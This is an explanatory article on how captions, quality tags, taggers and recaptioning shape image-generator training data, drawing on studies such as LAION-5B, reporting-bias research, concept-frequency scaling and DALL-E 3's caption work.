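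Pony V7's developer complained that the model's score tags were too weak, while some Anima users find tags from the same scorer too strong. Therefore, the scorer alone can't determine how much a tag changes a picture. A better test would generate many pictures for each of a few dozen artist tags, with and without "score_9", and measure how far each group is from the artist's real work.

Users who dislike the tags now have other options. The maker of at least one model fine-tuned from Anima left score tags out of the training text. CircleStone Labs also offers an Aesthetic version of Anima (ComfyUI Wiki, *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0*, July 2026), which it trained further on only high-quality images, with all quality tags removed from their text. This version doesn't need quality tags, and CircleStone Labs suggests deleting score tags from the positive and negative prompts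 if pictures look noisy or like "slop".

Removing the tags does not remove the preference, however. When every training image is one that somebody considers good and that judgment is missing from the text, the model learns that look as its default. Users then get that look without asking for it and have no word to turn it off.

### The case for keeping the tags

The best argument for quality tags is that they keep judgments of quality separate from everything else the model learns. A developer can then train on rough sketches and weak drawings, which may be the only pictures of a minor character, without making every generated image look rough. Park and colleagues removed few low-quality images from Illustrious's training set for a similar reason, and the model can imitate crude Microsoft Paint drawings when a user wants them.

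Tuning the whole model toward people's preferences has drawbacks that a tag avoids. Park and colleagues warn that it makes pictures less varied and later fine-tuning harder, so they released Illustrious without it. CircleStone Labs tells people who make LoRAs to use Anima's base version, which has no such tuning. The base version's default style is plain, and quality tags are one way to improve it. Anima's score tags are optional because training applied 50% dropout to them.

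Newer research supports the general idea of training on scores. *MIRO* (2025) describes a method that gives an image model scores from seven scorers during training. The method sorts the images by each score and divides them into grades with equal numbers of images. In Illustrious, by contrast, "average quality" covers five times as many pictures as "masterpiece". MIRO's seven scorers measure different things, including visual appeal, fit with the text and scientific accuracy, so a high grade on one need not mean a high grade on the others.

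*How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) compared a small model trained with and without this method:

| Measure | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 4.78 | 5.10 |
| Following prompts, overall | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Number of objects | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Position of objects | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Color of an object | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The higher aesthetic score is weak evidence because the method trains on a similar score. The other rows come from GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain what the prompt describes, and they show that training on scores does not necessarily make a model worse at following prompts. But some of the seven scorers reward pictures that closely match the text, and those scorers may account for most of the gain on GenEval. Pony's single score does not measure that match, so these results do not show that "score_9"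 would help a model put the cat on the correct side of the bench.

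## What web captions mention and what they leave out

Stable Diffusion and similar general-purpose models learned their vocabulary mostly from alt-text. Someone writing alt-text may only want to sell what the picture shows, whereas Danbooru's volunteers look at a drawing to describe it.

### How alt-text becomes a dataset

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the largest public collection of its time. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of this collection. Schuhmann and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

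1. Find the images that have alt-text, and have a program guess its language.
2. Download the images, and discard pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.
3. Run each image and its text through CLIP and measure how similar the results are. Discard English pairs that score below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26.

The last step removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion images. Of the 5.85 billion image-text pairs left, 2.32 billion have English text. Another 1.27 billion have text whose language the program could not identify, often the name of a product or place.

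Screen readers read alt-text aloud to blind visitors, who need a description of the image. Search engines also use alt-text to index pages, so a shop owner who wants to rank well has more reason to list keywords than to describe the image. The pairs that passed the filter include a picture labeled "Green Apple Chair" and another labeled "pink, japan, aesthetic image".

The filter also favors concepts CLIP already recognizes. If CLIP never learned the name of a regional dish, an accurate caption for it may score too low to be kept. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, observed that such filters can make a dataset less culturally diverse. Strict rules similarly narrowed the range of concepts in an earlier alt-text collection of 3 million pairs. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*,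 relaxed those rules to get 12 million pairs and more rare concepts.

Some mismatched image-caption pairs still get through. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for pairs whose text and image had no concept in common. They found that these made up 5% of LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million pairs, and 36% of a set from the photo site Flickr. When they checked 200 pairs from each by hand, the figures were 7% and 40.5%. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found that when a LAION caption names a person or an art style, the image shows it only about 60% of the time.

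### Why people don't call bananas yellow

Even an accurate caption leaves things out, and the omissions follow a pattern. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Per mile traveled in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

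Gordon and Van Durme, following the philosopher Paul Grice, argue that people say what a listener needs and leave out what the listener can assume, so people write "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil". They also argue that people write about what interests them, whether or not it is common.

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, found the same habit in descriptions of photographs. People described a Vespa scooter as yellow but did not mention the color of yellow bananas. In the COCO dataset, people had separately labeled the objects in each photograph, so the researchers could count what the captions omitted. Captions mentioned the most frequently omitted object about half as often as it appeared. Many of the omitted objects were small.

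Misra and colleagues then trained an image classifier to make two estimates. Leaving aside mentions of things that are absent, they combine as

chance of a mention = chance it is present × chance that people mention it if present

For the bananas, the classifier might estimate a 0.95 chance that they are yellow and a 0.10 chance that a caption would mention it if they are. Multiplying the two gives a 0.095 chance that the caption includes the word "yellow". This low figure fits a caption that omits the word, so the classifier can learn that people rarely mention the color without learning that the bananas are some other color. Separating the two estimates raised average precision in predicting caption words from 34.0 to 36.3 out of 100.

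An ordinary image generator does not make these two estimates. The prompt "a banana" will still produce a yellow one, because most bananas in the training pictures are yellow. The omission matters more when a user wants another color, as with the "yellow strawberry" that came out red.

### Counts, positions, negation and time

Leaving color out of captions is a fairly mild problem. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to a horse, since the color looks much the same on both. But examples of "before a game" help little with "before an exam", because the two look nothing alike.

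Researchers searched several collections of captions for the numbers two to ten, four position terms ("on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"), the negations "not" and "n't", and the time words "before" and "after". They then read 100 matches of each kind from each collection to see how many described something visible. In "Jeans under $25", for instance, "under" refers to price, not position.

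| Share of texts with | LAION-2B, keyword found | LAION-2B, after checking | COCO, after checking | Molmo training data, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 8.8% | 1.7% | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| Positions | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Time | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions, about 30 times the checked rate of 0.1% for all four position phrases combined. That 0.1% is still over 2 million of the 2.32 billion captions, so the phrases are scarce only in relative terms. The search missed other ways to describe position, such as "next to" and "behind".

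People have good reasons for these omissions. "A cat left of a dog" is ambiguous about whose left is meant, and it would be odd to write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat. COCO also instructed its caption writers not to describe what might have happened before or after the photograph.

To test whether people would mention these things if asked, Kamath and colleagues collected captions for the same 100 photographs under different instructions. The numbers show how many of the 100 captions had each kind of content:

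| Instructions | Counts | Positions | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's | 23 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Molmo's, which ask for counts and positions | 43 | 21 | 12 | 1 |
| The researchers' own, which ask for all four | 39 | 14 | 52 | 44 |

Because the photographs stayed the same, the differences must come from the instructions. Adding a 50-word minimum to COCO's instructions made counts and positions about twice as common, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or referred to time.

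### Whether more captions fill the gaps

If people keep leaving the same things out of captions, a larger collection will have the same gaps. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 CLIP models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. More training did not improve the models' results on position or time. It helped very slightly with negation and more with counting, though matching people at counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

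The largest model with individually reported scores chose the right position 28% of the time and scored 13% on negation. Guessing would give 25% on both. CLIP does worse than chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". When asked to choose the true caption for a picture of a red car, it picks "a car that is not red" over "a car that is not blue".

Captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem either. A CLIP model trained with them did better on negation (15.5%, up from 11.5%) but worse on the other three tests, including counting, where its score fell from 43% to 23%.

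Newer models that answer questions about images did much better. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored about 97% on both position and time, though only 65% on negation. Its training data is not public, so it is unclear whether better captions made the difference. In a small experiment on another model, the researchers raised the share of counting examples in the fine-tuning data from 7% to 39%. The model then scored 54.4% on counting, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data.

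These tests all concern models that interpret images, but they also matter for generators that use CLIP as their text encoder, because an encoder that ignores "not" passes little information about it to the image network. Text encoders trained on language alone have seen far more negation, but ordinary writing has reporting bias too. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that language models partly make up for what people leave unsaid, but overestimate how likely very rare things are.

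### How performance depends on frequency

Udandarao and colleagues asked how a model's success with any concept depends on how often that concept appears in training. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. Most were objects, with some places and activities. They counted each concept in five collections, the largest of which was LAION-400M, in three ways:

- **Captions:** A program reduced words to their dictionary forms and looked them up in an index. For "letter opener", it counted captions that contained both words.
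- **Images:** A tagger called RAM++ scored each image for the concepts, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.7.
- **Both:** They counted pairs in which the caption and the image both contained the concept, and used this number for their main results.

They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance rose by a roughly equal amount each time the count grew tenfold:

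performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training pairs with the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. These are the average accuracies of CLIP models of the same design trained on three of the collections:

| Pairs with the concept | 3 million pairs in all | 12 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16% | 52% |
| 1–10 | 12% | 26% | 52% |
| 10–100 | 17% | 32% | 57% |
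| 100–1,000 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39% | 57% | 71% |

The pattern held when only captions or only images were counted. It also held for a model trained on a set of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the tests were removed, and for one trained on 30 million synthetic pairs.

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Concepts with at most ten pairs in the largest collection scored 52%, higher than the 39% for concepts with thousands of pairs in the smallest. The rows cover different concepts in each collection, which may account for some of the difference, but a model probably also learns about a rare bird from pictures of other birds. Learning from related pictures may also explain the 52% for concepts with no pairs. Udandarao and colleagues also warn that their counting method misses some examples.

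### What a rare concept needs

In the 400-million-pair column, accuracy rises from 52.1% to 70.7% over three tenfold increases in the number of pairs showing a concept, or about 6.2 points per increase. Suppose, with invented counts, that 50 pairs show an ocarina, a small wind instrument, and 5,000 show a guitar. That difference is two tenfold increases, so at this rate accuracy would be about 12.4 points higher for the guitar.

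| Gain in accuracy | Extra ocarina pairs | Extra guitar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 450 | 45,000 |
| 12.4 points | 4,950 | 495,000 |

Matching the guitar would take 4,950 more ocarina pairs, 99 times the current number. Adding the same number of guitar pairs would raise accuracy on guitars by only about 1.9 points.

Someone who searches specifically for ocarinas could collect that many. A developer who gathers more of the web would need about 40 billion image-text pairs, nearly seven times as many as LAION-5B contains, to reach 5,000 ocarinas. Guitars would also become 100 times as common, so the formula would still put them 12.4 points ahead of ocarinas.

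In practice the gap should shrink, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%. Wang and colleagues trained models on 100 billion image-text pairs and found that scores on many standard, Western-centered tests had nearly stopped rising, while scores on tests of cultural diversity and less common languages were still improving.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. A large CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 73% on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, and 47% on the rare concepts. A larger one trained on a more carefully filtered collection scored 83% and 72%. Better models can therefore close much of the gap, though this comparison does not separate the effects of size and data.

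### Results for image generators

The evidence for image generators is weaker. Udandarao and colleagues had the 24 generators make four pictures for each prompt in eight test sets. Programs scored how attractive the pictures were and how well they matched the prompt. Scores rose with concept frequency, but less clearly than for CLIP, partly because the prompts mostly used common concepts. An attractiveness score is also poor evidence of whether a picture shows a particular object, such as an ocarina.

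Existing human ratings of the same generators gave inconsistent trends, so the researchers ran a small study. They used Stable Diffusion to make portraits of 360 public figures, and six volunteers compared the portraits with real photographs. The portraits' accuracy again rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in how often captions named the person. This is the researchers' most direct evidence about generation, but it covers only faces and one model.

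In another test, the researchers used three models to generate pictures of 25 rare and 25 common concepts, then used each picture to search a set of real photographs. The closest match showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for rare concepts than for common ones.

Verma and colleagues looked for the number of training images at which a model's likeness of a person or art style suddenly improves. They made 1,000 pictures of each of several hundred people and styles with versions of Stable Diffusion, then ranked the names by number of training images. The sudden improvement came at 200 to 600 images, depending on the model and the subject. Their method was designed to find a jump, so it is not well suited to ruling out a gradual improvement.

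Both studies compare different people, and some faces may be easier to learn than others. A better test would be to train several models on different numbers of pictures of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimate that this could cost $10 million for one person with 100,000 pictures.

### Later tests and objections

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how often the class appears in the training data than an ordinary classifier's does, and that the link weakens as the training set grows. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all its classes at once, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch, many of which leave out the common classes. An ordinary classifier also became less biased toward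 common classes when the researchers gave it a random subset of classes at each training step. More descriptive captions made CLIP less dependent on class frequency.

To test how CLIP handles combinations of concepts, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used photographs of objects that had never appeared together in its training data. Given a caption, CLIP found the matching picture about as well as it did for familiar combinations. Its success depended on how common each object was separately, and one rare object was enough to lower it.

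Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the combinations of words in captions matter. They measured how often two words appeared in the same caption, relative to chance. CLIP recognized an object 14 percentage points less often when it was pictured with the least associated objects than with the most associated ones. This test used generated pictures, and a generator may draw unusual pairs badly. But the gap was still 10 points when Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs.

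The two results are compatible if CLIP can find an unusual pair when a caption names both objects, but is easily misled when it must identify only one. The photographs Wiedemer and colleagues used also showed real scenes, which contain few truly strange pairs.

For image generators, the best test of combinations comes from *Imbalance in Balance* (2025). The researchers chose pairs of concepts that never appeared together in their data, such as a piano and a submarine. They trained a generator further on pictures of each and then asked for both in one picture:

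| Piano pictures | Submarine pictures | Successful pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| 150 | 150 | 56% |

Five times as much data made little difference, but removing 99% of the piano pictures nearly tripled the success rate. A second pair, twins and a volcano, gave a similar result. Because the length of training stayed the same, the generator also saw each submarine picture about 50 times as often in the balanced set. The improvement may come from that repetition as much as from having fewer pianos. A concept's share of a generator's training can matter more than its total count.

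### Rare in the world, in pictures or in captions

A concept can be rare in a dataset for different reasons. Nearly everyone has a spleen, but few photographs show one. Yellow bananas are common in photographs, but captions rarely mention their color. Groups of exactly seven cats are probably rare in life, in photographs and in captions.

Gordon and Van Durme compared text with the world by using crash statistics and human anatomy as independent facts, but they had no pictures. Misra and colleagues could compare captions with pictures because people had separately labeled the objects in COCO. Kamath and colleagues went further by keeping the pictures fixed and changing what people wrote about them. They noticed that few of the pictures showed more than two of any object, so better instructions alone would not supply many examples of "seven".

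Udandarao and colleagues counted captions and images separately, but both counts predicted performance, so their results cannot show which matters more. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a program that finds recurring visual features in real photographs and compares how strongly they appear in generated ones. Features that were rare in the photographs tended to show larger errors. Because the study used images without captions, it cannot show whether people had also left those features unmentioned.

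To find out which kind of rarity causes a failure, a researcher has to vary the pictures and the words separately, as Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh did with colored shapes. None of the studies of web data has repeated that experiment with a generator trained on real photographs.

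## How taggers and captioning models spread labeling habits

Volunteers will not add 130 million missing tags by hand, and nobody will write careful captions for billions of web images, so developers have models write many of the labels. A tagger supplies tags, while a captioning model, or captioner, writes sentences. Both learn from text that people wrote, so they can reproduce those people's labeling habits on pictures that no person has labeled.

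### Building a tagger from a booru

SmilingWolf, in *WD EVA02-Large Tagger v3*, outlines how to build a widely used anime tagger from Danbooru posts up to February 2024:

1. Use 90% of the posts for training and another 5% for testing.
2. Discard images with fewer than ten general tags, which volunteers have probably not finished tagging.
3. Delete every tag that has fewer than 600 images.
4. Train a network to give each remaining tag a score between 0 and 1.
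5. Pick a threshold, and apply the tags that score above it.

This leaves 10,861 tags by Grio43's count: 8,106 general tags, 2,751 characters and four ratings. The cat bus from *My Neighbor Totoro*, with 111 posts in spring 2026, and Gollum, with 13, fall far below the cutoff, so the tagger cannot apply either tag, however clear the drawing is. A developer who replaces a collection's tags with this tagger's output removes such tags from the training text.

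Other developers set similar limits. *Danbooru2021* lists two older taggers, one that kept only the 7,112 most common tags and another that kept only the top 6,000. PixAI, whose 2025 tagger has about 13,500 tags, also required 600 images per tag. *OppaiOracle experimental-X1.1* set the minimum for general tags at 450 images each.

To measure the effect of a cutoff, *danbooru-tagger-v1*'s developer checked how many of the distinct general tags on 11,639 recent posts each tagger could produce. SmilingWolf's tagger could produce 50.6% of them, and the developer's own, which has 24,000 general tags, could produce 91.4%. The tags SmilingWolf's tagger lacks are mostly rare, so it should still cover a much larger share of the tags on any one post.

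### Thousands of yes-or-no answers

In multi-label training, a tagger learns to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for every tag. With 24,000 tags and about 28 on a typical post, more than 99.8% of the correct predictions are "no". A tagger could therefore do well in training by predicting "no" for nearly every tag.

The developer of *danbooru-tagger-v1* used a common remedy called asymmetric loss. It makes an absent tag count for little unless the tagger was confident that the tag applied. For an absent tag with score p,

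error = −q⁴ · ln(1 − q)

where q is p − 0.05, or zero if that is negative. The ordinary error is −ln(1 − p).

| Score for an absent tag | Ordinary error | Asymmetric error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 2.303 | 0.990 |

This also makes missing tags less harmful. If a picture shows a scarf that no volunteer tagged, a score of 0.5 for "scarf" adds about 0.02 to the error instead of 0.69.

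The program showed pictures with rare tags up to four times as often. Adding about 16,200 tags that SmilingWolf's model lacked reduced the share of correct tags among the tagger's top 20 from 76% to 4%. The new tags started at the default score of 0.5, which was higher than the scores of tags the model had already learned. The developer fixed this by starting each new tag at a score that matched how common it was.

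### Thresholds and accuracy

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of a picture's tags that the tagger finds, but reduces precision, the share of the tags it assigns that are correct. SmilingWolf reports that the two are equal at a threshold of 0.5296. PixAI recommends 0.30 for general tags and 0.75 for characters, and suggests 0.10 for general tags when finding every tag matters more than avoiding mistakes.

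In one of PixAI's comparisons, its tagger had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.36, while SmilingWolf's had a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.52. Two developers who ran these taggers on the same pictures would train their generators on quite different text.

Taggers are much better at names than at descriptions. *Danbooru Tagger*, which describes a model trained on posts up to November 2025, gives F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall:

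| Kind of tag | Number of tags | Average over tags | All tags pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 11,046 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Character | 9,148 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Artist | 17,171 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Common tags dominate the pooled score, but every tag counts equally in the average, so the gap between the two for general tags suggests that the less common ones score lower. Some of the difference between names and general tags may come from missing test labels, since volunteers probably omit general tags more often than names.

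Accuracy on rare tags is mostly unknown. Of the 13,970 tags in *danbooru-tagger-v1* with 100 to 1,000 training examples, only 67 appeared at least five times in the test posts. A tag on 600 of Danbooru's 11 million pictures would appear less than once, on average, in a sample of 11,639 pictures.

### The relabeling loop

Developers often use an existing tagger to prepare the data for the next one. Grio43, for example, corrected tags using one of SmilingWolf's taggers, which had learned from volunteers' tags. Grio43 then trained a small model on the corrected tags, mainly to add about 20,000 rare tags to the vocabulary, and trained OppaiOracle on the resulting data. According to *Volunteers wanted*, Grio43 also supplies cleaned tags to another developer and is publishing some of them.

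Labeling habits can survive this process or even grow stronger. In a hypothetical case, volunteers tag 80% of large scarves and 20% of small ones. A tagger trained on these tags with a standard loss function will learn to score large scarves 0.8 and small ones 0.2, even if it recognizes every scarf. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, the tagger will tag every large scarf and no small ones.

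| Tags used to train the next model | Large scarves with the tag | Small scarves with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' tags | 80% | 20% |
| Volunteers' tags plus the tagger's additions | 100% | 20% |
| The tagger's tags alone | 100% | 0% |

In both lower rows, "scarf" has moved closer to meaning "large scarf". A review limited to disagreements, like Grio43's, would miss an untagged small scarf with a score of 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would catch it, but would also flag many pictures without a scarf.

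Several taggers are also direct descendants of SmilingWolf's. PixAI kept the part of the network that processes the image unchanged and retrained only the last layer. The developer of *danbooru-tagger-v1* started from the same model and retrained all of it. That tagger did better overall but worse on small details such as flowers, so for its successor, *Kagami-24k*, the developer used older taggers' scores as a second set of training labels:

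target = 0.35 × previous model's score + 0.65 × average score of three SmilingWolf taggers

If the previous model gives "bouquet" 0.60 and the three older taggers average 0.40, the target is 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.47. The program used these targets for the 7,800 general tags that the models shared. It reduced the targets' influence during training, so that volunteers' tags mattered more toward the end.

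This raised average precision on the same 11,639 posts from 0.467 to 0.509, and the new tagger beat SmilingWolf's on flowers and small worn items. Older taggers can thus pass on skills that fresh training would damage. But the test measures agreement with volunteers' tags, so it cannot show whether the new tagger recognizes flowers better or only imitates more closely how volunteers tag them.

Mistakes can spread the same way. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user complained that all of SmilingWolf's taggers apply "tokyo (city)" to anything that vaguely resembles a city. If this one user's impression is right, a developer who labels pictures with these taggers would teach a generator that the tag for Tokyo means any city.

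PixAI offers its tagger for uses that include helping to write captions and supplying text for image models. It warns that the tagger mirrors Danbooru's styles, tropes and demographics. Grio43 tells developers not to train on OppaiOracle's output unless a person has reviewed it.

### How OpenAI replaced most human captions

Recaptioning replaces the original text of training images with captions written by a model. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* made the method popular in 2023, when OpenAI used it for its image generator DALL-E 3. In the paper, Betker, Goh and colleagues argued that people leave out background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen, as well as positions, counts, colors, sizes and any writing in the picture. They expected a model to include these details.

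Their first captioner had the same habits as the people. It was a language model that received a compressed version of the image from CLIP and learned to predict the words of the accompanying text. It wrote good captions but was reluctant to describe details. Betker and colleagues therefore trained it further on a small set of captions about the main subject only, which gave them "short synthetic captions". They repeated the step with long captions that covered everything in view, which gave them "descriptive synthetic captions". For a photograph of a bathroom, the texts were:

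| Kind of text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Alt-text | "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" |
| Short synthetic caption | "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor" |
| Descriptive synthetic caption | Five sentences about the bathtub, a wooden wall, three hanging lights, a window and a potted plant, with words such as "luxurious" and "serene" |

They then trained three generators of identical design on the same images, for 500,000 updates of 2,048 images each. The first received only the original text. The second received 95% short synthetic captions and the third 95% descriptive ones, with original text for the rest. Each generator made 50,000 pictures. They used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched a caption and multiplied the scores by 100.

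Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better than the one trained on original text when measured against the original captions, and markedly better when measured against descriptive captions. The published charts run from 25.8 to 27.2 points for the original captions and from 31.0 to 33.5 for the descriptive ones, so the gains were probably no more than about 1.4 and 2.5 points.

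The larger gain comes partly from the model's familiarity with the captioner, which produced both the training text and the descriptive captions in the test. CLIP also measures positions and counts poorly, and these were among the details the new captions were supposed to add.

Betker and colleagues next compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive captions. They dropped the 65% mixture halfway through because it was far behind. Among the other three, a higher share of descriptive captions always gave a higher score, although the chart of their scores spans only 0.7 points.

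"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" mixes some human-written captions with the synthetic ones because a generator picks up any regularity in its training captions, and human text varies more. If every caption starts with "a" or ends with a period, prompts that don't may work badly. The paper does not report a generator trained on synthetic captions alone, so its experiment does not show how much the last 5% of human-written captions matters.

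DALL-E 3 itself used 95% synthetic captions, and it did much better than two other generators on tests of prompt following:

| Test | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| The same prompts, lengthened by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Colors | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Shapes | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Textures | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

Betker and colleagues warn against attributing all of this to the captions, because DALL-E 3 differed from its predecessor in many other ways. The controlled experiment is better evidence for recaptioning, and it showed smaller gains.

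DALL-E 3 also inherited the captioner's weaknesses. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were, so DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". The captioner also often invented the genus and species of plants in botanical drawings, even when the correct name was printed on the page, and DALL-E 3 then did badly when a prompt named a species.

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reported similar gains from further training an existing generator on synthetic captions. It also suggested tuning captioners to give more detail in narrow areas such as hairstyles and clothing, which Danbooru's volunteers had been tagging by hand since 2005.

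### Why longer captions are not always better

By 2025 recaptioning was standard, but developers chose the captioner and caption length mostly by intuition. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of those choices. The researchers continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion on one million images, in the same order each time, and changed only the captions. They then tested the results with prompts about more than 1,000 subjects, using four prompt lengths for each subject and generating ten images per prompt.

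Extra training on captions from the strongest of three captioners made the generator better at following prompts of every length. Training on captions from the two weaker captioners, which more often described things that were not in the images, made it worse at following very short prompts.

Training on the original web captions produced the most attractive pictures. Brack and colleagues think this is because a small model has to divide its capacity between learning how good pictures look and learning what words refer to. It learns mostly the first when captions barely describe the picture, while detailed captions make it learn the second. They measured attractiveness with the LAION predictor, which favors photorealism, so the result may be weaker evidence about beauty in general.

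Training on long captions also made pictures bland when the prompt was short. For "fog rolling into New York City", the generator trained on long captions produced much less varied images than the one trained on web text. Other short prompts often produced plain gray backgrounds. If training captions describe every notable background, a prompt that mentions none is unlike the training captions, and the model produces the most generic one. Tag dropout addresses the same problem in anime models.

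Captions of random length worked best. They gave the highest scores for following prompts, recovered most of the lost attractiveness and reduced the loss of variety. Three other ways to vary captions had mixed results:

- More randomness in the captioner's choice of words helped slightly.
- A new caption for each pass through the data made pictures a little more attractive, but the generator followed prompts less well.
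- Captions in the voices of 20 characters, such as a photographer and a biologist, made the generator much worse at following prompts.

The choice of captions also shifted the balance of men and women in pictures of people at work.

Zeng and colleagues, however, found that training with five captions per image improved their generator, especially when they had few images. They used a different collection and a newer captioner, which may explain the disagreement. They also got better results when they cropped each image before captioning it, so that the caption would not mention details the crop had removed, such as a crown.

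Cheng and colleagues found that false statements do more harm than omissions in model-written captions too. However, they checked the captions' accuracy with LLaVA, which had also written some of them.

### An audit of seven caption collections

In October 2026, Oh, Park and colleagues published the most detailed check so far of what captioners write, in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. They had recaptioned about 490 million images from nine collections, and they compared their captions with seven existing sets for the same images. For each set of about 5,000 captions, they went through these steps:

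1. Keep only the first 64 words of each caption, so that long captions have no automatic advantage.
2. Have a language model break the text into single claims about objects, attributes, relations, counts, style, camera, lighting or visible writing.
3. Show a judging model the image, and ask whether the image supports each claim. The answer can be yes, no or uncertain.
4. Count the supported claims per caption, and the share of claims that got a "no".

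On larger samples, they also measured how repetitive the captions were and how closely their wording matched user-written prompts. These are the main results. The answers come from the first of two judging models, which had also broken the captions into claims. "Stock opening" means a phrase such as "The image shows".

| Images | Existing captions | Stock opening | Supported claims: existing / new | Claims answered "no": existing / new |
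|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp (web) | Recap-DataComp | 0.4% | 8.5 / 13.7 | 17.7% / 3.5% |
| LAION-POP (web) | LAION-pop-Llama | 0.8% | 10.8 / 14.2 | 7.7% / 3.1% |
| PD12M (public domain) | Official release | 99.98% | 8.6 / 14.3 | 10.3% / 3.4% |
| Danbooru | Danbooru-Florence | 77.3% | 6.4 / 12.7 | 21.7% / 5.8% |
| Conceptual 12M (web) | LLaVA-NeXT | 0.2% | 9.8 / 14.6 | 6.9% / 3.0% |
| Conceptual 12M (web) | PixelProse | 100% | 10.7 / 14.6 | 12.9% / 3.0% |
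| Conceptual 12M (web) | Qwen3-VL, about 12 words | 0% | 6.3 / 14.6 | 1.4% / 3.0% |

The new captions had more supported claims in all seven comparisons and fewer false claims in six. The exception was the comparison with a set of very short captions, which contained few claims and were rarely wrong.

The existing Danbooru captions did worst. More than one in five of their claims got a "no", and 99.5% of the captions began with one of 100 five-word sequences. Every PixelProse caption had a stock opening because the developers' instructions required one. Only 1% to 2% of the new captions had stock openings.

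An opening that appears on every caption gives a generator no information about the picture, takes up room in the text encoder, and makes the training text less like users' prompts. Betker and colleagues had worried about this kind of regularity. But Oh and colleagues did not train any generators, so their audit does not measure how much harm these openings do.

The researchers were also grading their own captions, using a judge from the same model family as their captioner. To guard against bias, they added a second judge, from Google's Gemma family, which ranked the caption sets similarly. Seven volunteers checked 137 claims from the Conceptual 12M captions without knowing which set each came from. The judges agreed with the volunteers about 85% of the time, but that figure is based on only 43 claims and could easily be off by ten points.

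### What the instructions change

The seven comparisons do not separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the model, because the existing captions came from different models as well as different instructions. Oh and colleagues separated the two by giving one captioner two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they asked it to "generate a detailed caption" and be as descriptive as possible. In their own version, they told it to start with the main subject or action and then move on to clothing, surroundings, lighting and camera framing, roughly as a user might write a prompt.

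| Images and judge | Supported claims: plain / new instructions | Claims answered "no": plain / new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual 12M, Qwen | 11.0 / 14.6 | 2.2% / 3.0% |
| Conceptual 12M, Gemma | 10.6 / 13.8 | 4.5% / 6.6% |
| DataComp, Qwen | 10.6 / 13.9 | 2.6% / 3.6% |
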